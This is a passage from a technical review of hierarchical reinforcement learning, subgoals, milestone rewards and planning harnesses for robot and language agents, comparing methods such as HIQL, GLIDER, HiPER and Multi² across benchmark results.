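Here $\sigma$ is the relative size of the critic's errors, and $\Phi(x)$ is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below $x$. If the goal is $T$ steps away, the flat policy goes wrong with probability $p(T)$. With subgoals $k$ steps away, the high-level policy is $T/k$ moves of $k$ steps each from the goal, and the low-level policy is $k$ steps from the subgoal, so the hierarchy goes wrong with probability at most $p(T/k) + p(k)$. In this example the bound is lowest, at 16%, when $k = 10$, because both decisions are then equally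 hard. It rises to 39% with subgoals 2 or 50 steps away.

Assuming independent errors strongly favours the hierarchy, as Park and colleagues acknowledge. A neural network usually makes similar errors at neighbouring positions, which cancel out when the positions are compared. If the errors on either side of the agent had a correlation of 0.99, the flat policy would choose wrongly only 8% of the time, and the hierarchy would have far fewer mistakes to correct.

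HIQL applies this idea with a single critic, $V(s,g)$, which estimates how close state $s$ is to goal $g$. The high-level policy learns to propose as subgoals the states that stored trajectories reached $k$ steps later, with more weight on those estimated to be closer to the goal. The low-level policy learns to imitate the stored actions, with more weight on those estimated to lead closer to the subgoal.

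In AntMaze, one of their tests, a simulated four-legged robot has to find its way through a maze. On one dataset for the large maze, HIQL scored 88.2% and a flat policy with the same kind of critic scored 50.7%. A version of HIQL that used the next state as its subgoal scored 49.0%, so adding a second level helped there only when the subgoals were further ahead. Park and colleagues also measured how often the policies chose the correct action in a maze game. For goals at least 50 steps away in unfamiliar mazes, HIQL chose correctly 59.9% of the time and the flat policy 47.5%.

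However, a noisy critic may be only part of the explanation. On the same AntMaze dataset, plain imitation with no critic scored 20.2%, and imitation with a hierarchy scored 63.9%. Subgoals may also help because actions are easier to learn when the target is nearby.

*Efficient Hierarchical Implicit Flow Q-learning for Offline Goal-conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) identifies two weaknesses in HIQL. Its policies use a Gaussian, or bell-shaped, distribution, which works badly when there are several good options. If an agent can go around a wall on either side, the average of the two routes runs into the wall. This problem shouldn't affect language agents, because a language model can give substantial probability to two very different subgoals. HIQL also has a limited ability to represent goals in complex observations such as images, which could matter for agents that work from screenshots.

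### A billion steps of data

HIQL shortens the distance over which its policies have to act, but its critic still learns one step at a time. Seohong Park, who led that work, later tested the effect of shortening both with Frans and other colleagues in *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (2025). They asked whether offline methods can solve hard tasks if they get enough data. In three of their four simulated tasks, a robot arm rearranges eight cubes or solves one of two button puzzles, and in the fourth, a humanoid walks through a giant maze. They generated up to a billion steps of data for each task, about 1,000 times the usual amount. They also removed other difficulties, for example by giving the agents exact positions instead of images.

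None of the four standard methods tested solved all the tasks, even with a billion steps. All four failed completely on the eight cubes, and their scores often levelled off far below 100%. Making the networks up to 35 times larger helped on some tasks but did not fix the problem.

To test whether the horizon was responsible, they built a simpler task, a combination lock. The agent has to choose the right one of two actions in every state, and a mistake sends it back to the start. They compared one-step updates with 64-step updates on locks of 256 to 4,096 states. On the longest lock, 64-step updates shorten the chain from about 4,096 updates to 64. As the locks got longer, one-step learning got worse faster than 64-step learning, and its errors grew with distance from the goal. The two learners fitted their own targets about equally well, but the one-step learner's predictions were much further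 from the true values, as expected if errors build up along the chain.

Back on the robot tasks, Park and colleagues shortened the two horizons separately:

- Multi-step updates for the critic, with the same flat policy, improved results on many of the tasks.
- A hierarchical policy trained only by imitation helped on a different set of tasks. On the eight cubes, no method without a hierarchy got above zero.
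- SHARSA, their own method, shortens both horizons. An imitation policy proposes several subgoals, a critic trained with multi-step updates picks the best, and another imitation policy acts toward it. A variant that also uses a critic to pick the actions was the only method to make real progress on all four tasks.

These comparisons are important because, if a long chain of updates is the only problem, developers can shorten it with multi-step updates, which need no subgoals. The results with eight cubes are the best evidence that the hierarchy has another benefit.

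No method mastered all four tasks, and multi-step updates have a drawback. They give credit for whatever the stored trajectory did over the next few steps, which assumes that those steps were close to optimal. *Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that learning from fixed-length segments can make good and bad policies indistinguishable, even with unlimited data. For example, a segment that ends with the $180 tent in the basket looks as good as one that ends with a cheaper tent, unless the learner also considers what the agent still has to buy.

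It is unclear how much of this carries over to language agents. The shortest lock had 256 states, while agents get at most 50 steps in ALFWorld and 15 in WebShop, so errors have far fewer steps in which to build up.

### Several subgoals in a row

A hierarchy can also lose information. HIQL's low-level policy receives only the subgoal, so it will head toward a bad subgoal because it cannot detect the mistake. *Chain-of-Goals Hierarchical Policy for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned RL* (Choi, Lee and Seo, 2026) instead uses one network that produces a series of subgoals, from the furthest from the agent to the nearest, and then an action. Each output depends on all the previous ones and on the final goal, much as a language model's answer depends on the reasoning written before it. The subgoals are internal vectors, not text, and the tests are again simulated control tasks.

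The table shows average success rates in percent. The flat method uses the same kind of critic training as HIQL. The last column shows results for the chain with a Transformer, the architecture behind language models, instead of the simpler network that Choi and colleagues chose.

| Task | Flat | HIQL | Chain of subgoals | Chain, with a Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot, giant maze | 0 | 65 | 78 | 66 |
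| Robot arm, one cube | 99 | 41 | 97 | 19 |
| Robot arm, two cubes | 23 | 2 | 54 | 11 |
| Robot arm, three cubes | 2 | 2 | 42 | 2 |

With one cube, the flat method did far better than HIQL. Choi and colleagues attribute this to HIQL's low-level policy losing information about the final goal, which matters when the robot has to put a cube in exactly the right place.

In the Transformer column, the chain of subgoals did about as well as HIQL in the maze and with three cubes, better with two cubes, and worse with one. Much of the chain's lead over HIQL therefore seems to depend on the network architecture, and the idea may not work as well in a language model.

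### Could better exploration explain the gains?

A hierarchy may also help an agent explore when it collects its own data. Nachum, Tang and colleagues (2019), in *Why Does Hierarchy (Sometimes) Work So Well in Reinforcement Learning?*, traced most of the benefit in their experiments to exploration. An agent that commits to a subgoal for ten steps gets somewhere new, while one that varies each action at random tends to stay near where it started.

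Nachum and colleagues used four tasks in which a simulated four-legged robot moves through corridors or pushes blocks. Hierarchical agents learned these tasks well, while flat agents made almost no progress. The researchers then trained a flat "shadow" agent on a mixture of data, 70% from its own attempts and 30% from those of a hierarchical agent. With rewards summed over three steps, the shadow agent did about as well as the hierarchical one on every task except the maze, where it was slightly worse. A flat agent with the same multi-step rewards but only its own data still failed. The hierarchy had helped mainly by finding good experience, which a flat agent could also learn from.

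Two simple ways of exploring each matched the hierarchical agent on three of the four tasks. In one, a flat agent alternated every few steps with another agent that practised reaching random positions. In the other, five flat agents took turns at random.

This explanation cannot account for a gain when both agents learn from the same fixed data, because neither explores during training. HIQL's lead over its flat counterpart must have another cause. The shadow experiment suggests that a flat agent with good data and multi-step rewards should often be enough, and the multi-step results from the billion-step study partly support that. However, most of the shadow agent's data came from its own attempts, so unlike a strictly offline learner, it could find out which actions it had overrated.

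Exploration can also affect results when all updates are offline. If each agent collects its own dataset, the hierarchical agent may collect better data. The same problem arises when training alternates between offline updates and new attempts, as in MiRA. Exploration may even matter at test time in household and science tasks, where an agent has to search rooms for objects. An agent that sticks to the subgoal "find the apple juice" might search more thoroughly than one that reconsiders at every step, even if both learned from the same data.

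Nachum and colleagues limit their conclusions to the designs and tasks they tested. For example, they did not study whether hierarchical agents transfer their skills to new tasks more easily.

### A hierarchical language agent trained on stored attempts

*Divide and Conquer* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduces GLIDER, a language agent with both levels. The high-level policy reads the task and the current observation and writes a subtask. The low-level policy reads the subtask and the observation and chooses actions until that subtask ends. Both policies use the same language model with different prompts, so the hierarchy adds hardly any parameters.

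In one ScienceWorld task, the agent has to find an animal and take it to a red box in the kitchen. ScienceWorld gives partial credit as the agent makes progress, so the high-level policy gets a reward of 0.75 for the subtask of finding an animal and focusing on it, 0.08 for going to the kitchen with it, and 0.17 for putting it in the box. The low-level policy gets a reward of 1 each time it completes a subtask.

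The agent first learns to imitate expert trajectories, which GPT-4 has split into subtasks. It then goes through offline reinforcement learning, with critics for both levels, on the expert trajectories and twice as many weaker ones from partly trained agents. Hu and colleagues tested the agent on 211 unfamiliar variations of the ScienceWorld tasks. The scores below are on a scale of 0 to 100 and include partial credit.

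| Model and training | Without hierarchy | With hierarchy | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B, imitation and offline learning | 48.5 | 53.6 | 5.1 |
| Llama 3B, imitation and offline learning | 56.9 | 61.3 | 4.4 |
| Llama 8B, imitation only | 41.9 | 50.2 | 8.3 |
| Llama 8B, offline learning only | 50.2 | 57.1 | 7.0 |
| Llama 8B, imitation and offline learning | 53.9 | 68.3 | 14.4 |

The hierarchy helped in every comparison, but the largest gain, for the 8B model, may partly reflect a weak baseline. Without a hierarchy, the 8B model did worse than the 3B model, perhaps partly because the 3B model is from a later generation of Llama. The gain of 4 to 5 points for the smaller models may be closer to what one should expect.

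The imitation-only row involves no critic, so critic errors cannot explain its gain of 8.3 points. One possible explanation is that a nearby target makes actions easier to imitate, as with the robots. Another is that GPT-4's subtask labels, which the flat agent's training examples don't include, contain useful information.

The agents also seem to have learned from different exploratory data. In examples from Hu and colleagues, agents with and without a hierarchy try to boil apple juice. The flat agent fetches a thermometer and a pot, tries to pick up the juice before finding it, and stops. The hierarchical agent searches the cupboard and the fridge, finds the juice, puts it on the stove, and discovers that the stove is broken. If the training data contained many pairs like this, the hierarchical agent learned from better experience, and the objection from Nachum and colleagues applies despite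 the offline updates.

GLIDER's score depended heavily on its offline training data. It scored 29.7 with only expert trajectories, 36.0 with only weaker ones, and 68.3 with the standard mixture. These differences are larger than any effect of the hierarchy. A fair comparison would give both agents the same stored attempts.

The hierarchy may also help with transfer, which Nachum and colleagues did not test. Hu and colleagues held back three kinds of task, including boiling, and let the agents practise them online. GLIDER began with higher scores than agents trained with two standard algorithms, and improved faster. An agent that has learned a subtask such as getting a thermometer and a metal pot can reuse it whether the goal is to boil water or freeze juice.

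### One model that switches between subgoals

*HiPER* (Peng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trains a hierarchy on-policy, so its results don't show whether a hierarchy helps when training on fixed data. At every step, a single language model writes whether to keep or switch its subgoal, the subgoal itself, and an action. If it keeps the subgoal, it copies the old one. Nobody supplies the subgoals, and the only reward comes from the environment, with no extra reward for reaching a subgoal.

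HiPER then assigns credit at both levels:

1. The switch decisions divide the attempt into segments, each with one subgoal.
2. Each action gets an advantage relative to how well the agent was expected to do from that state with that subgoal. At the end of a segment, the calculation uses the critic's estimate for the point where the agent chooses its next subgoal.
3. Each subgoal gets an advantage as if its whole segment were a single step.
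4. Each decision to keep or switch gets credit based on whether switching looked worthwhile.

The last of these uses the formula

$$A^{\text{switch}} = (q - \beta)\,[V^{\text{high}}(s) - V^{\text{low}}(s, o)]$$

where $q$ is 1 for a switch and 0 otherwise, $\beta$ is the probability that the model would switch, and $o$ is the old subgoal. $V^{\text{high}}$ is the expected return if the agent chooses a new subgoal, and $V^{\text{low}}$ is the expected return if it keeps the old one. Suppose these are 0.5 and 0.3, and the model switches 20% of the time. A switch then gets +0.16 and a decision to keep the subgoal gets −0.04, so the model learns to switch more often in that state.

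Peng and colleagues ran the most useful ablation among these language-agent studies. HiPER prompts the model for subgoals and assigns credit at two levels during training, so they gave the same prompt to methods with ordinary credit assignment. One of these is PPO, the older on-policy, critic-based method that HiPER builds on. The table shows average success rates on ALFWorld over three training runs of the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model.

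| Method | Usual prompt | Prompt with subgoals |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 68.2% | 81.3% |
| GRPO | 71.1% | 69.8% |
| GiGPO | 86.7% | 91.1% |
| HiPER | – | 95.3% |

HiPER beats ordinary PPO by 27.1 points. Writing subgoals accounts for 13.1 of those points, and two-level credit for the other 14.0. Better exploration is a less likely explanation for the 14.0 points because PPO with the new prompt also commits to subgoals, though the two agents may well explore differently as training goes on.

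The subgoal prompt did not improve GRPO, and GiGPO's gain from it is doubtful because the score with the usual prompt came from the original GiGPO experiments. When Cheng and colleagues retrained GiGPO without subgoals in the prompt, it reached 90.9%. Before any training, asking for subgoals lowered the model's success rate from 8.3% to 2.9%, so the model had to learn how to use them.

HiPER leads GiGPO by 4.2 points when both use the same prompt, and the spread between GiGPO's runs is 3.6 points. Most of that lead came from tasks in which the agent has to cool an object, where HiPER scored 96.7% and GiGPO 76.8%. On the longer, two-object tasks, HiPER scored 91.3%, slightly below GiGPO's 92.9%. Peng and colleagues expected explicit subgoals to help most when a task has several dependent parts. A comparison with GiGPO using the ordinary prompt supports this, but when both methods use the same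 prompt, the two-level credit shows no benefit on the two-object tasks.

With a 7-billion-parameter model, HiPER reached 97.4% on ALFWorld and 83.3% on WebShop. With a smaller model, GRAFT, which uses a graph of visited states and no subgoals, reached 97.4% and 82.3%, while HiPER reached 95.3% and 71.4%. The experiments differ in other ways, but a second level of decision is not the only way to get high scores on these benchmarks.

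### Separate training for the planner and the executor

GLIDER trains its two policies in the same way and in the same parameters. Park and Kwon (2026) argue in *Multi²* that planning and acting need different training. Their planner learns subgoals by imitation alone. Their executor first learns from stored data with offline reinforcement learning, then trains in the environment with a penalty for moving too far from the offline policy. Both start from the same language model, but each has its own adapter, a small set of extra trained parameters.

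The results are for Llama 3.1 8B on ScienceWorld, ALFWorld and TextCraft, a game in which the agent combines ingredients according to recipes. Tasks are familiar if they have the same structure as those in training, and unfamiliar otherwise.

| Test | GRPO (flat) | GLIDER | Multi² |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceWorld, familiar | 25.8 | 60.5 | 67.6 |
| ScienceWorld, unfamiliar | 4.6 | 34.4 | 30.7 |
| ALFWorld, familiar | 8.6 | 43.6 | 57.9 |
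| ALFWorld, unfamiliar | 7.5 | 37.9 | 56.4 |
| TextCraft | 5.5 | 9.5 | 35.6 |

Multi² did better than GLIDER on everything except unfamiliar ScienceWorld tasks. The comparison with GRPO is a poor test of hierarchy because this GRPO baseline had barely learned ALFWorld. It completed under 9% of the tasks, while other researchers have reported more than 70% with a much smaller model. GLIDER's scores here are also well below those Hu and colleagues reported, which included about 72% and 75% on ALFWorld. The two teams used different versions of Llama and defined their test sets differently, so it is hard to tell how much of Multi²'s lead would remain against GLIDER at its best.

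Park and Kwon also removed the hierarchy from their own system, which is a better test. A single model chose an action directly from the task description and observation. In their plot of results on familiar ScienceWorld tasks, the hierarchical version has a clearly higher median, and its whole distribution is shifted upward. A version with one adapter shared by the planner and executor also did worse than Multi², which supports the argument for training them separately.

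The training method also mattered. When both policies learned only by imitation, the median score was competitive, but the agent failed more often. The worst combination was training the planner with reinforcement learning and the executor by imitation. This fits the idea that the executor gains more from practice than the planner does, because it has to handle rejected commands and unexpected observations.

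As with GLIDER, the executor receives the subgoal and the observation but not the task. If the subgoal is just "open the article on *The Chair*", the executor is not told that the user wants a filming location in Pennsylvania, so it has no basis for choosing the television series over the 2007 film. HiPER avoids this problem because the same model has the task in its input when it chooses each action.

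The single model in Park and Kwon's comparison also never writes subgoals, so its lower score may come from the lack of subgoal text rather than the lack of a second policy. In HiPER's experiments, adding subgoal text alone raised PPO's score by 13 points.

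## The case that explicit subgoals are unnecessary

HiPER's agent writes its own subgoals and learns only from the environment's reward, yet it does about as well on ALFWorld as agents that get milestones from a programmer or a stronger model. Developers may therefore not need to supply subgoals.

Proponents of this view argue that a capable model already breaks a task into parts when it reasons, because it learned from text in which people do the same. Training on final outcomes then strengthens the intermediate goals that lead to success and weakens the others, without anyone naming them. A subgoal written in advance rules out routes that its author did not think of, and the planner, checker or reward weight that comes with it can fail. On this view, explicit subgoals make up for the weaknesses of particular models, and developers should give models more practice instead.

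People who argue that explicit subgoals are unnecessary often conflate two claims. The first is that subgoals don't help, so an agent would do as well without any, including its own. The second is that subgoals do help, but the agent can form them itself, so nobody needs to supply them. Removing a supplied checklist tests only the second claim. Testing the first would mean stopping the agent from setting subgoals at all, which is hard when a model can plan in its reasoning. HiPER's ablation comes closest to that test. Asking the model to write subgoals helped with PPO, which is evidence against the first claim and for the second, but it did not help with GRPO.

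### Training on outcomes alone

Wei, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *WebAgent-R1*, trained two small models on web tasks with a reward of 1 or 0 at the end of each attempt. The models first imitated 9,460 demonstrations. They then practised on the 647 WebArena tasks outside WebArena-Lite, using a version of GRPO for multi-step tasks, and WebArena's own rules decided which attempts had succeeded. To keep the input short, the harness replaced old pages with a brief placeholder but kept every past action. These are the success rates on WebArena-Lite:

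| Model | Before training | After imitation | After outcome-only training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 6.1% | 20.0% | 33.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.5% | 20.6% | 44.8% |

MiRA reached 41.2% with the same Llama model, solving six fewer tasks. That difference is well within the noise, but the result still shows that a model of this size can reach MiRA's level without milestones. Outcome-only training also contributed more than one might expect from MiRA's results. It accounts for two thirds of the Llama model's total gain, whereas imitation accounted for two thirds of MiRA's gain with Gemma.

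However, WebAgent-R1 practised on real WebArena tasks, which probably resemble the test tasks more closely than MiRA's generated ones. It also learned from rule-based checks, whereas MiRA learned from a judging model that sometimes accepts wrong answers. We therefore cannot tell from this comparison what milestones would add to WebAgent-R1's set-up.

The best case for outcome-only training on ALFWorld and WebShop is GRAFT, which scored higher than BEACON without using milestones. But GRAFT also gives each action its own credit. Outcome-only reward doesn't require GRPO's uniform credit, so evidence against uniform credit is not evidence against outcome-only reward. *Explore More, Drift Less* (2026) also claims in its subtitle that outcome-only reward can suffice for long-horizon interactive agents.

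Other results point the other way. *T1* (2026) describes a 122-billion-parameter model that learned to carry out long tasks in a Linux terminal. When the developers first tried training it with a pass-or-fail reward, it never beat the version trained only on examples, and they switched to a denser reward computed from running the agent's work. The first attempt could have failed for many reasons, but a model of this size is not weak by the standards of this literature.

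*ERA* (2025) includes a more direct comparison, for a model that sees images and carries out household tasks. With outcome reward only, the model completed 46% of unfamiliar tasks. Adding a reward for subgoals raised this to 49%, adding a reward for good behaviour raised it to 47%, and adding both raised it to 60%. On shorter object-handling tasks, all four versions scored between 41.7% and 43.8%. The subgoal reward did little by itself, and the 14-point gain from the combination is hard to attribute to either reward.

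*OpenClaw-RL* (2026) cites work in which agents that operate screens, play text games or write code did better with a reward for every step plus the outcome reward than with the outcome reward alone. A model assigns each step's reward by looking at what happened after the action, so this method needs no list of subgoals. These results support giving agents more frequent feedback, and milestones are only one way to do that.

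### Planning that emerges in training

If outcome-only training rewards useful intermediate goals, signs of this should appear during training. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning*, looked for such signs in eight models as they trained, mostly on mathematics problems, some of which included images. They divided each model's output into planning tokens, which belong to phrases that steer the reasoning, such as "let's try a different approach", and execution tokens, which are everything else, including calculations.

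They found the planning phrases by statistics. They collected sequences of three to five words from correct solutions, grouped those with similar meanings, and kept the 20% of groups that turned up in the most solutions. Then they tracked both kinds of token during training with GRPO:

- Early on, the models quickly became more certain about their execution tokens. Wang and colleagues interpret this as the models mastering low-level skills such as arithmetic and formatting.
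- Later, the range of planning phrases widened, while the variety of steps that followed any given phrase stayed about the same. Accuracy and the length of the solutions rose at the same time.

The two phases overlap, and the first was short or absent in the stronger models. Wang and colleagues also had GPT-4o classify the errors in failed attempts. Planning and strategy errors fell more during training than other errors did.

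This is a correlation, and longer solutions have more room for different phrases. Wang and colleagues therefore tested the idea by changing the training. Their method, HICRA, adjusts GRPO's advantage $A$ for planning tokens only:

$$A^{\text{HICRA}} = A + 0.2\,|A|$$

HICRA computes each token's advantage as the attempt's reward minus the group's average. If two of eight attempts succeed, each token in a successful attempt gets +0.75 and each token in a failed one gets −0.25. For planning tokens, HICRA changes these to +0.90 and −0.20. On AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, a version of Qwen3 with 4 billion parameters scored 65.1% with HICRA and 60.0% with GRPO. With Llama 3.1 8B, HICRA's scores on six sets of problems ranged from 1.4 points worse than GRPO's to 2.1 points better.

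The adjustment only adds credit. A planning phrase that is equally common in successes and failures gets no credit on average under GRPO but gets a positive amount under HICRA. HICRA therefore encourages planning language whether or not it helps, which probably explains some of the greater variety of planning phrases under HICRA. The better scores suggest that this encouragement was useful for some models.

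For agents, the finding is suggestive at most. A phrase such as "let's try a different approach" is not a subgoal, because it names no condition for the agent to reach. The experiments also involve written problems, where the model receives no new observations between steps. Wei and colleagues describe web agents that gain basic skills quickly during training, plateau while they try different strategies, and then improve more slowly. But they did not measure planning, and they drew the boundaries between these phases from the shape of the training curves.

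The finding supports the claim that nobody needs to plan for the models, but it counts against the claim that planning doesn't help, since the models improved most at planning.

### Routes that a supplied plan rules out

When Gemini 2.5 Pro completed web tasks, it often missed a milestone, so valid routes that a supplied list leaves out are common. Researchers have to vary the supplied plan to find out how much harm it can do.

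*From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) compared agents fixing software bugs with and without a plan. The standard plan has four stages: find the relevant code, write a test that reproduces the bug, edit the code, and validate the fix. The study ran four models on 497 issues from SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of real bugs, with this plan, with no plan, and with six altered versions of the plan. Together with a smaller set of harder issues, this gave 21,120 attempts.

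Without a plan, Devstral-small, a coding model, still roughly followed the four stages in order, and GPT-5 mini went through most of them. Both succeeded only slightly less often than with a plan. The two DeepSeek models mostly went straight from reading code to editing it, and DeepSeek-R1's success rate fell substantially. So the models that had learned a good workflow in training hardly needed a plan, but the others needed to be given one.

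The plan also caused some failures. Each model fixed 11 to 34 issues only without the plan, and 4 to 16 of these remained after repeated runs to remove the effect of chance. In these cases, the plan told the agent to reproduce the bug first, and the agent wrote a faulty test and kept editing the code to satisfy it. Without the plan, the agent skipped the test and made the right change. Liu and colleagues warn that the models may have seen some of these fixes in training, which would make skipping the test look better than it is.

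A bad plan was worse than no plan. When Liu and colleagues deleted only the reproduction stage from the plan, Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini wrote fewer tests to reproduce the bug than they had with no plan, and their success fell notably. The incomplete plan made the models less likely to take a useful step that they would otherwise have taken on their own. DeepSeek-V3 also did worse when the plan began with an added stage for running the project's existing tests, whose long output seems to have distracted it from finding the bug.

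But repeating the standard plan every five steps raised every model's success rate. If the only problem with supplied plans were that they restrict the agent, more frequent reminders should have lowered it. *Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents* (2026) likewise reports that successful repairs followed the standard workflow more closely than failed ones, although the off-plan steps in successful repairs also looked productive. An agent may leave the plan because it is already struggling, so the correlation does not show that leaving the plan causes failure.

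A simple calculation shows why the same plan can help one model and hurt another. Let $a$ be the agent's success rate without a plan, $b$ its rate with a suitable plan and $c$ its rate with an unsuitable one. If a supplied plan is suitable with probability $q$, it helps on average when

$$q > \frac{a-c}{b-c}$$

Suppose that a weak agent succeeds 20% of the time alone, 40% with a suitable plan and 10% with an unsuitable one. Supplying plans raises its overall success rate if more than a third of them are suitable. For a strong agent with rates of 70%, 75% and 50%, more than 80% of the plans would have to be suitable. As a model improves, a suitable plan helps less, but an unsuitable one can still do a lot of harm.

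### Whether stronger models need less structure

Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*, tested plans that agents write for themselves. Their harness asks the model for a plan before its first action, gives it a tool for updating the plan, and shows it the current version at every turn. In the comparison runs, they removed all of this and kept everything else the same. These are the results on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified for three sizes of Nemotron-3, an open model family, and for Mistral Medium 3.5:

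| Model | Success without plan | Success with plan | Cost per task without plan | Cost per task with plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3 30B | 13.6% | 25.2% | $0.02 | $0.09 |
| Nemotron-3 120B | 46.6% | 44.0% | $0.25 | $0.34 |
| Nemotron-3 550B | 67.8% | 65.8% | $3.31 | $2.33 |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 69.0% | 68.6% | $4.65 | $3.14 |

Only the smallest model's gain is statistically significant. The pattern was similar but weaker on 89 terminal tasks, where the smallest model solved four more tasks with a plan and the others solved the same number or one or two fewer.

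The plan mainly kept the smallest model from stopping early. Its typical attempt lasted 5 turns without a plan and 40 with one, and the share of attempts that ended before it had edited any code fell from 69% to 28%. Wei and colleagues found a similar effect when they told OpenAI's o4-mini to think before each web action. Its success rate rose from 15.9% to 36.9% and its steps doubled from 5 to 10, while its responses stayed the same length. In both cases, the instruction may have helped by keeping the agent working, regardless of what the plan or thoughts contained.

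The two strongest models used their plans to stop sooner. They spent fewer turns checking a fix they had already made, which cut costs by about 30%. So the plans helped even here, though they hardly affected the success rate.

Fan and colleagues removed the written plan, but the model could still plan. The lack of a gain for strong models therefore fits the claim that these models form subgoals in their own reasoning, but it is little evidence about whether they need subgoals at all. Model size is also an imperfect measure of ability, and each configuration ran only once per task.

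Engineers who build long-running agents have reached a similar view by trial and error. In March 2026, an engineer at Anthropic described a harness for building whole applications, with separate agents that planned the product, wrote the code and tested the result. With Claude Opus 4.5, the coding agent worked in sprints, one feature at a time. Given a one-sentence request for a tool to make video games, the harness produced a working game maker, while a single agent produced one with an unplayable game. The harness cost more than 20 times as much as the single agent.

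When Opus 4.6 came out, the engineer removed the sprints. The coding agent then worked coherently for more than two hours on a music production program. The engineer kept the planner, because without it the coding agent started coding at once and built an application with fewer features. The engineer also kept the testing agent, but had it review the build once at the end instead of after each sprint. The testing agent still found functions that the coding agent had not implemented, such as a record button that recorded nothing.

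The sprints, which were removed, set the order of the agent's work. The planner and tester stayed. The planner turned a vague request into a definition of the finished product, and the tester compared the product with that definition. A stronger model may need less help dividing up its work but still need someone to specify what counts as done. The planner's instructions also kept technical detail out of the specification, for fear that an error there would carry over into everything built on it.

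These are one engineer's observations, without a controlled trial, and the sprints were removed at the same time as the model changed. An earlier attempt to simplify the harness all at once had made the results worse. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a cleaner case. Claude Sonnet 4.5 used to finish early when its input was nearly full, so engineers made the harness clear the input and restart the model from a written handover. With Opus 4.5, the resets brought no benefit because the newer model no longer stopped early. The case shows that a harness component can stay in place after the weakness it was built to fix is gone, though a reset isn't a subgoal.

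Coding tools differ in whether they plan explicitly. According to *DCAS* (2026), Claude Code and OpenCode call for a structured plan before any change to the code, while mini-swe-agent, a program of about 100 lines, has no planning stage. Some agents save their plans as files in the project, but it is still unclear whether those files improve the work, according to *An Exploratory Study of Agent Plans for Agentic AI Coding Tools* (2026).

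The best reward design may also depend on model strength. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (2026) compares four designs on a trip-planning benchmark, ranging from a dense reward to one given only for complete success, with the same data and settings. According to *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey, smaller models in this comparison gained from rewards that changed in stages, while larger ones learned faster with simpler dense rewards. The larger models needed less elaborate guidance, but the reward that suited them was still dense.

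### When success is too rare

The main objection to outcome-only training is that GRPO gets no training signal from a group in which every attempt fails. If the agent succeeds with probability $p$, a group of $G$ attempts has no successes with probability $(1-p)^G$ (*Tev*, 2026). The last column below shows how large a group must be for a 90% chance of at least one success.

| Success rate | Groups of eight with no success | Attempts needed for a 90% chance of a success |
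|---|---|---|
| 20% | 17% | 11 |
| 10% | 43% | 22 |
| 5% | 66% | 45 |
| 2% | 85% | 114 |
| 1% | 92% | 230 |
| 0.1% | 99% | 2,302 |

When the success rate is 20% or more, the reply is weak, because the policy can learn something from most groups. Between about 5% and 10%, outcome-only training wastes roughly half to two thirds of its groups, which is tolerable if each attempt takes little compute. Below about 2%, it is close to useless without another source of signal. Tev's developers estimate that untrained open models succeed on roughly 10% or fewer of their attempts at long tasks, so the problem is worst at the start of training.

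In WebAgent-R1, Wei and colleagues tried skipping the imitation stage and training a 3-billion-parameter model only on outcomes. The model started with a 6.1% success rate and got slightly worse. At that rate, about 60% of groups of eight attempts would contain no success. They think the model knew too little about web tasks, since it often produced incomplete commands. Imitation raised its success rate to 20%, and outcome-only training worked from there. A model can therefore get past low success rates without milestones if it has demonstrations to imitate.

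An average success rate can understate this problem, though. Suppose an agent succeeds 20% of the time, but 38% of the time on the easier half of its tasks and 2% on the harder half. About 44% of groups of eight attempts then contain no success, compared with 17% if every task were equally hard. Nearly all of these failed groups are on the hard tasks, so the agent keeps improving on tasks it can already do some of the time. Milestones could help a great deal here, because if 30% of attempts at a hard task reach the first milestone, about 94% of groups will contain both attempts that reached it and attempts that did not.

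The length of the task matters in the same way. *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching* (2026) contains a theorem that, with outcome reward only, the number of attempts needed to reach a given success rate grows exponentially with task length, because the useful part of each update shrinks relative to the noise. The length at which this becomes a problem depends on the agent's error rate. In the simple model of an agent that cannot recover from mistakes, success falls to 5% after about 58 steps if the error rate is 5% per step, about 300 steps if it is 1%, and about 3,000 if it is 0.1%.

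Better models can thus handle longer tasks, but sufficiently long tasks remain difficult. A model that makes one mistake in a hundred steps may no longer need milestones for a web task of a dozen steps, but it still could for a software project of several thousand. Larger groups of attempts are a poor substitute for milestones on such tasks. T1's developers report that a single batch of attempts takes hundreds of hours of computing in isolated test environments, and at a success rate of 1% they would need 230 attempts per task to be reasonably sure of one success.

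## Whether the milestones themselves produce the gain

When success is too rare for outcome-only training to work well, milestones may look like the obvious remedy. But a better score with milestones does not prove that the milestones caused the improvement, because adding them usually changes other things too:

- The agent gets feedback throughout an attempt. Another informative signal, such as a judge that scores every step, might help just as much.
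- The feedback contains knowledge from a programmer or a stronger model, which the agent could also receive as demonstrations or instructions.
- Some methods learn from a filtered set of attempts.
- Some begin with a critic that has already learned from other agents.
- The new method may use more compute, and its developers may tune it more carefully than the baseline.

| | BEACON | MileGPO | MiRA |
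|---|---|---|---|
| Denser reward | Yes | Yes, but so does its baseline, GraphGPO | Yes |
| Outside knowledge | Rules that programmers wrote | None | Gemini 2.5 Pro writes and checks the milestones |
| Filtered data | No | No | A critic learns first from short, successful attempts |
| Pre-trained critic | No critic | No critic | Yes, with 12 billion parameters |
| Extra compute in training | Very little | Very little | A second critic and about 26,000 checks per run |
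| Different settings for each benchmark | No | Yes | Tested on one family of benchmarks |

Run-time checklists have the same problem with compute. In Wang and colleagues' experiment with Gemini 2.5 Pro, a plain agent that could think for longer may have done as well as one with a checklist.

In an ablation, researchers remove or change one part of a method and retrain the agent. This can rule out one of these explanations only if the rest of the method stays the same.

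### Random cut points

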